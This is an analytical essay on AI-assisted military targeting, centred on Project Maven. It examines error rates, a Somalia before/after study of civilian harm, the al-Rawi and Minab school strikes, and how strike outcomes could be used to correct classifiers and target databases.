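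The reason for the gap probably remains. A model learns what targets look like in its training images, and its score drops when they look different. In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly on images with snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An overall score also depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time in clear conditions and 20 percent of the time in bad ones. If 80 percent of the test images show clear conditions and the rest show bad ones, its overall accuracy is 60 percent, but a unit that uses it in bad weather will get 20 percent accuracy.

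The software's own confidence scores cannot replace checking either. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental Air Force targeting program had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent. He blamed the training data. At those rates, an officer who trusted the scores would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications, when there were actually about 75.

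The error rate for actual strikes also depends on how many of the model's mistakes analysts catch, so the military has to measure it by checking the strikes themselves.

### The claim that AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters of AI targeting argue that better information will spare civilians. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson, answering questions from Airwars and The Intercept, called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

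Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) make the more careful version of this argument in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the research organization CNA. They analyzed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians came to harm. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked that location, where there were civilians and friendly troops. Software that compared the location of the reported threat with the aircraft's aim point might well have caught the error.

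This is good evidence that AI could prevent some kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't show that the systems now in use do so. Inside Story concludes from Manson's book that Maven's builders mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and don't seem to have paid much attention to reducing civilian casualties. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically, and that the answer may differ from one task to another.

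AI could also make each strike safer while increasing the total harm over a war. Suppose a command without AI carries out 100 strikes a day and 10 percent of them harm civilians. With AI it carries out 1,000 a day, the tenfold increase that CSIS attributes to Maven, and only 5 percent harm civilians. Each strike is half as likely to harm civilians, but the number of harmful strikes rises from 10 a day to 50. Even if the faster campaign ended sooner, as a supporter could argue, it would have to last only a fifth as long for the totals to match.

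### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to test the claim on real strikes is a study of Somalia that Airwars and The Intercept published on November 18, 2026. The US military introduced Maven's software at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on for the date. The study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the results:

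| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

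The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The share rose by about 6 percentage points, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With so few strikes, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 17, so the data are compatible with a large increase in risk but also with none.

Changes in American policy are a strong rival explanation. President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions, according to The Intercept (2019). Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, says the new rules also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower-ranking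 commanders.

The timing fits this explanation better than it fits Maven. Amnesty says American strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total, according to reporting archived on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page. More than ten of those twelve months came before Maven. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation that used Airwars data to review 884 air operations and also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorizing strikes.

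The study's "before" period mixes more than a year under the old rules with about eight months under the new, looser ones, which cover the whole "after" period. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017 with the months after Maven arrived, since the looser rules applied throughout both. Airwars dates the strikes it records, so researchers could do this now, although the April to November group would be small.

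Maven could still have contributed to the later strikes. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, notes that Maven's goals included finding more targets and striking them faster. If the software found targets that analysts would have missed, some of the additional strikes happened because of AI, and measuring only harm per strike would leave out the deaths they caused.

The data may also be unreliable. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries carry out strikes in Somalia and that a vague reference to "international partners" may not mean the United States. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which were "US supported." That is far below Airwars' figure of 64 for its "before" period, although the UN period is slightly shorter and the definitions may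 differ.

Airwars' totals have also changed. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet in early 2020 its minimum for the entire period since 2007 was 71. Airwars must have added incidents or changed what it counts. If most of the additions are strikes from 2018 and 2019, when journalists and human rights groups were paying more attention to Somalia, better recording could explain part of the rise. For example, if 28 percent of strikes harmed civilians in both periods, but Airwars detected 50 percent of those strikes in the first period and 72 percent in the second, the recorded rate would still have risen from 14 to 20 percent.

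The data support Shabibi's cautious conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they don't rule out that it helped. For example, the looser rules alone might have raised the share of harmful strikes to 28 percent, and Maven might have kept it to 20. Somalia should have been a relatively favorable place for the software, since Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

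### The records that would settle the question

To find out what the software did, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar ones that didn't. For each strike, they would need to know:

- whether Maven flagged the target, which version did so, and whether a person had already spotted it
- the label and confidence score that the software gave
- the rules in force, the rank of the officer who approved the strike, and how long the review took
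- the type of target, the weapon, the time of day and the collateral damage estimate
- who or what the strike hit, as established by investigators who didn't know whether AI was involved

Anyone estimating error rates would also need the cases in which Maven flagged something and an officer decided not to attack. Without these, they couldn't tell whether people were catching the software's mistakes, or whether the software had helped anyone call off a bad strike.

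The military has some of this information for individual cases. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation of the El Buur strike, which found that the attackers had mistaken a woman and her child for a man. The strike came four months after Maven arrived in Somalia, so it belongs to the study's "after" period, but it is not publicly known whether the software played any part.

The Pentagon seldom records or discloses AI's role in a way that would allow a comparison. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says none of them examined the technology used to select the target. In the al-Rawi case, Central Command first told Airwars there was no indication AI was used, then said it couldn't tell. This looks fixable. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Project Maven, already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence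 products, according to its former director. Staff could copy that notice into the strike log.

Researchers would also need far more strikes than Somalia provided. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 14 and 20 percent, they would need about 610 strikes with AI and 610 without. The Iran campaign was large enough, but if Maven supported almost all of it, as Hudson says, there may be too few strikes without AI for a comparison. The military could create a comparison by introducing each new version of the software in randomly chosen units a few months before the others.

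US Africa Command is releasing less information about its strikes in Somalia. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 132 American strikes there in 2025, a record, and at least 74 more by July 2026. The command's press releases no longer include casualty assessments and sometimes leave out where the strike took place. Oladipo reports that the command describes the pause in casualty estimates as temporary.

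## Correcting classifiers and target databases from strike outcomes

An error rate shows a command how often its targeting goes wrong, but not what to repair. If 10 percent of strikes hit the wrong target, the cause might be a classifier that mistakes trucks for launchers, a map that nobody has updated, or both. To fix the cause, staff have to trace individual errors back to it and then change something:

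1. When they nominate a target, they record whether software contributed and how.
2. After the strike, someone checks the damage, the harm to civilians and the identity of whoever or whatever the weapon hit.
3. If something went wrong, investigators find out why.
4. Staff correct the cause, which may be the model, its threshold, the target database, the weapon or the casualty estimate.
5. They test the correction on new cases before relying on it.

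Skipping any of these steps can make the others useless. A command that checks outcomes but doesn't log the software's part in identifying the target will learn that it hit a truck, but not whether the model or an analyst mistook the truck for a launcher. If the command traces the error to the model but never retrains the model, it will probably make the same mistake again.

### Recording whether AI was used

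On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few meters away. His brother told Airwars that the family needed two days to gather his remains.

Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. In January 2025, the Pentagon sent al-Rawi's brother a condolence letter that didn't explain the circumstances of the death. That summer it acknowledged that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

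Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson said that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had followed the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

Both statements could be true. Investigators who never ask about AI will find no indication of it, and investigators didn't ask about it in the American assessments that Airwars has read. But in that case, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. If the investigators did examine the targeting process closely enough to rule out AI, it is hard to see why the command couldn't say whether the strike was among those Moore meant. The Pentagon had evidently matched the death to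 a strike, since it wrote to the family, but it apparently couldn't match that strike to a record of what the software had done.

A log entry from the time of the nomination would have settled the question if it described what the software did. "AI was used" could mean that a model found the car or only that a program displayed it on a map. The log would also have to cover dismissed targets, and the software would have to write most entries itself. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield."

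### Finding the cause of an error

Even a complete log wouldn't show that software caused al-Rawi's death. If the parked car was a lawful target, whoever selected it was right, and the mistake was in failing to expect or notice a man standing beside it. If the car belonged to an uninvolved neighbor, the identification was wrong. The military hasn't said publicly what the car was. The two explanations call for different repairs, as do other common errors:

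| Error | What investigators would find | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | The person or object was never what the classifier or analyst thought | Training data, model, threshold or the analyst's procedure |
| Stale data | The record was once right, but the site has changed | The database entry, and others that may have the same fault |
| Weapon miss | The weapon landed away from its aim point | Guidance, fuze or release procedure |
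| Faulty casualty estimate | The target was right, but the strike harmed more civilians than planners expected | Assumptions about who is present and how far the blast reaches |

A weapon miss is usually the easiest error to recognize, since an analyst can compare the crater with the intended aim point. To separate a wrong identification from stale data, investigators have to establish whether the record was ever right. Detecting a faulty casualty estimate requires a count of the people who were there. One strike can combine several errors, for example if a bomb kills the wrong man in a house where planners wrongly thought he was alone.

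Fixing the wrong component can make a targeting system worse. If a missile aimed at a real launcher goes astray and hits a bus, staff may log the strike as a false positive and return it to the developers. The training data will then contain a clear picture of a launcher labeled "not a launcher." Retraining will make the classifier less accurate even though it was right about the launcher, and the faulty guidance unit will stay in service.

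When the classifier is at fault, staff can raise the threshold or retrain the model. Raising the threshold works well if most of the false positives have low scores. It does little about a rescue worker who scores 95 because the developers labelled rescue workers as militants in the training data, as Lavender's reportedly did. Staff would have to remove those people from the training data or relabel them, then retrain the model.

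### Selective labels

To retrain a model, developers need labels, which are the right answers for past cases, such as "launcher" or "truck." After a strike, the military has a reliable label only if someone checked what the strike hit, and it usually has none for people and objects it never struck.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as a leading example. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing them. A model that does well on released defendants may therefore do badly on jailed ones, especially if judges relied on something that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

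Analysts can't learn from strikes alone how many real targets a classifier misses. Suppose a model scores 10,000 people and flags 100 of them, and reliable checks show that 90 of the 100 were militants. Its precision is 90 percent. The strike records would be the same whether the 9,900 people it didn't flag included 30 militants, meaning the model found 75 percent of all the militants (90 of 120), or 900, meaning it found 9 percent (90 of 990).

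Strike outcomes leave out the people whom the model flagged but an officer rejected, so they don't measure the model's own precision. If a model flags 200 people, officers reject 50, and 135 of the 150 strikes hit militants, the strikes are 90 percent right. The model's precision could be anywhere from 67.5 percent, if all 50 rejected people were civilians, to 92.5 percent, if all were militants. If a commander sees the 90 percent and removes the officers' review, the error rate might rise from 10 percent to 32.5 percent.

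Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve the problem by using differences between judges. If judges receive similar cases, the most lenient one releases many defendants whom the others would have jailed, and the outcomes of those releases provide some of the missing labels. Officers who review targets presumably differ in the same way. If the software assigned cases to them at random, checking the strikes approved by the most permissive officer would show how often stricter colleagues were right to refuse. The method would use only existing differences between officers, since no decent military would approve doubtful strikes to collect data.

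Analysts could also take a random sample of the rejected and unflagged cases and investigate them thoroughly without striking anyone. A court has no equivalent option, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But whether a man belongs to an armed group, or whether a building is a barracks, doesn't depend on anyone attacking it. The investigations would take analysts' time and, for people, would mean closer surveillance of many who have given no cause for suspicion.

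### Records that confirm themselves

Labels can also be wrong in a way that hides every error. If a command records every man it kills as a militant, its records will show:

measured precision = men recorded as militants ÷ men killed = 100 percent

The result is the same whether the true precision is 95 percent or 20 percent. A command can produce this result without an explicit rule if its log keeps the label assigned at nomination.

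Retraining on such records repeats the error and can strengthen it. Suppose a model's training data include 500 supposed militants, 25 of whom, or 5 percent, are civilians. The command then kills 1,000 men whom the model selected and adds them all to the training data as militants, although 400 were civilians. Now 425 of the 1,500 examples, or 28 percent, are mislabeled. If many of the 400 were rescue workers who often made short phone calls, the new model will treat such calls as stronger evidence of militancy than the old one did.

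Testing the new model on a separate part of the same records wouldn't reveal this, because the rescue workers would be labeled as militants there too. Public information doesn't make clear whether any military has retrained a model this way, but one that wants to avoid doing so can add an "identity not checked" category to its log. That category accurately describes most strikes, and developers can leave those cases out of both the training data and the calculation of precision.

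### What damage reports and identity checks can show

A command might consider it equally likely that a classifier's precision is 90 percent or 60 percent. It can learn more about which figure is right from a few identity checks than from any number of damage reports.

Suppose a command considers it equally likely that its classifier's precision is 60 percent or 90 percent, and then receives a report that a strike destroyed a building. A bomb destroys a civilian's house as easily as a militant's, so the report is equally likely at either precision. The odds between the two stay at 1 to 1, even after 10,000 such reports.

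Next, staff choose ten strikes at random and reliably establish whom each one hit. Six of the ten identifications were correct. For any particular order of results, the probabilities are:

if precision is 90 percent: 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000053

if precision is 60 percent: 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.001194

The results are about 22.5 times as likely if the precision is 60 percent as they are if it is the higher figure. The two figures started out equally likely, so the probability that the precision is 60 percent is now 22.5 ÷ 23.5, or about 96 percent. If nine of the ten had been correct, the probability of the higher figure would have been about 91 percent.

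Ten checks are enough here only because 90 and 60 percent are far apart. If the choice were between 90 and 85 percent, nine correct identifications out of ten would raise the probability that the precision is 90 percent from 50 percent to only 53 percent. In practice, the precision could be any value, and a command would need the larger samples discussed earlier to estimate it, but it could detect a serious problem from ten checks.

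### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, years after it had become a school. Most reporting attributes the mistake more to this outdated data, which people maintained, than to a classifier. A post-strike finding that a building was a school can prevent a similar mistake only if it reaches the database from which staff choose targets.

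The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The separate walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and the play area is visible in a 2018 image. The school also had its own website.

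The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 noted them in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the play area were already there. Newer images would have helped, but someone also had to check whether they still matched the label.

Accounts differ on why nobody did so in February. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which a source calls the cause "obviously old info" and says officials understood it within days. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency." The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information,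 though it isn't clear why they expected this. These accounts are compatible if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff relied on another, or if only some people saw the warnings.

Other safeguards were weak or missing. US doctrine includes a process called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. No member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site, because such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Planners were in a hurry, and Maven did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage, which suggests that later reviewers mostly relied on the same record as earlier ones.

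An early Washington Post article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported that officials had wrong intelligence and thought the building was an arms depot. This left open the possibility that they had confused two buildings. If so, correcting a label or coordinates would fix the error, and a search for old records might miss similar cases. Later reporting better supports the explanation that the record was out of date.

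AI did play some part. People involved in the inquiry said that staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Klare says the site was on an AI-generated target list, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The software may have moved the site up the list, but it relied on a label that people had written and failed to correct. In March, officials quoted in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a republished New York Times report, said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The officials who described the inquiry in September put more weight on excessive reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. The company has an interest in saying so, but nothing reported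 so far suggests that retraining a classifier would have removed the school from the list.

The death toll remains uncertain:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets.
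- Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead in all, while CNN cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. One of these may have confused the total with the number of children.
- Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave a figure of at least 156, according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. His breakdown reaches 156 only if it includes a teacher's unborn child.

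Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed its figures. The names that Human Rights Watch matched are some evidence that the regime didn't invent the figures entirely, but they can't establish the total.

Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it." The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it doesn't appear to have published the report since.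 A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would never take effect if the Pentagon didn't declare the report complete.

### Getting findings into the target database

Damage assessment for a strike like the one in Minab usually has three stages. The first two are the quickest and establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike but still hadn't ordered the third by early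 July.

That gap matters because the DIA also maintains the target database. Its analysts would have studied the failed entry and could have looked for others like it. Instead, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command "locked down" what the separate inquiry had learned from interviews, and only a handful of officers could see it while the strikes on Iran continued.

A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two couldn't run at the same time. The official also said the inquiry had to be separate from agencies that might have contributed to the strike. That concern is reasonable, because the DIA would have been reviewing its own data. But Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. They have the better argument about the database, because Central Command could have kept the interviews confidential and still told the DIA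 which entry was wrong, how old its imagery was and where the 2019 remarks had been stored.

The DIA may also have had reasons to be careful. In 2025 it carried out the third stage of assessment for the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request, and its analysis undermined President Trump's account of the damage. Its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's anonymous sources thought senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. The source may be wrong about their motives, but analysts who remember what happened to Kruse may well hesitate to volunteer unwelcome findings.

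The database makes corrections difficult. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

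MIDB gives each target a "basic encyclopedia" reference, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If the strike log and every assessment carried the same reference, a finding such as "this was a school" could be linked directly to the entry that caused the error. The system could then block that entry from new target lists until an analyst had reviewed it.

Satellite images show that a clinic near the school was also walled off from its surroundings between 2022 and 2024. An analyst who relabels only the school might leave the clinic listed as part of the base. A fuller correction would also check the rest of the compound, other old military sites where new walls or gates have appeared, and the remarks that analysts have left in unconnected tools. The remarks are probably the easiest place to begin, because they record what analysts have already noticed.

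This work requires people, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find any for targeting, which he called a moribund career field. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. After the first day of the war, about 12,000 of the campaign's roughly 13,000 targets had not yet been struck. The military hasn't said whether anyone rechecked them using what officials had learned about Minab.

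### Testing the repair

Since the strike, Palantir has built a tool into Maven that reexamines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well the tool works would also require knowing how many it missed.

A proper test would use sites whose true status analysts had established independently and that developers hadn't used to build the tool. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, 200 of them stale. A tool that catches 90 percent of the stale entries and wrongly flags 5 percent of the current ones would produce 670 warnings, of which 180 would be right. Analysts would have to check nearly four warnings to find each stale entry, and the tool would miss 20 stale entries. Officers in a hurry might start to ignore the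 warnings, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

Testers should also look for new mistakes. A model that has learned to recognize rescue workers may start to miss militants who drive ambulances, and a tool used to detect playgrounds may miss clinics. The damage model that improved only on artificial images shows why testers shouldn't test a repair only on the kind of case used to make it.

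As more units use the same software, each fault and each fix will affect more of them. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record and pushed for its adoption across all military branches by September, according to a Reuters report cited by Military Times. An error that one command finds in a shared model is likely to affect the others, so the correction has to reach all of them.

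### Limits of learning from strikes

Identity checks are often slow. At the Iran pace of about 340 targets a day, the command will strike roughly 10,000 more targets before a 30-day check gives its first result. Some findings take years, as the revised toll at El Buur did. By then, developers may have replaced the model several times, which would make the result weak evidence about the current version. Quick, partial checks during a campaign can therefore be more useful than thorough ones completed after it ends.

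The checks can also be wrong. In the earlier calculation, suppose the true precision is 60 percent, but the checks wrongly confirm half of the misidentifications. On average, eight out of ten checks will then show a correct identification. An analyst who gets that result and trusts it completely will calculate a 62 percent chance that the precision is 90 percent. Accounting for the false confirmations would give an 80 percent chance that it is 60 percent. Staff therefore need to estimate how reliable their checks are.

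Even accurate labels go out of date. War changes how civilians behave, as it did in Gaza, and an enemy who learns that the software detects launchers may hide them in ordinary trucks. Retraining also changes which people the model flags, so the error rate measured in earlier strikes doesn't apply to the new version.

A better classifier doesn't settle how much harm to civilians a commander will accept. In a hypothetical campaign where each strike targets one person, better software raises precision from 80 to 95 percent, so the number of civilians mistaken for militants and killed falls from 20 to five per 100 strikes. Encouraged by this, the command allows strikes on more crowded houses, and the average number of bystanders killed rises from one per strike to three. Total civilian deaths rise from 120 to 305 per 100 strikes. Further corrections to the model or the database could not prevent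 this increase, because it results from the command's decision to accept more bystander deaths.
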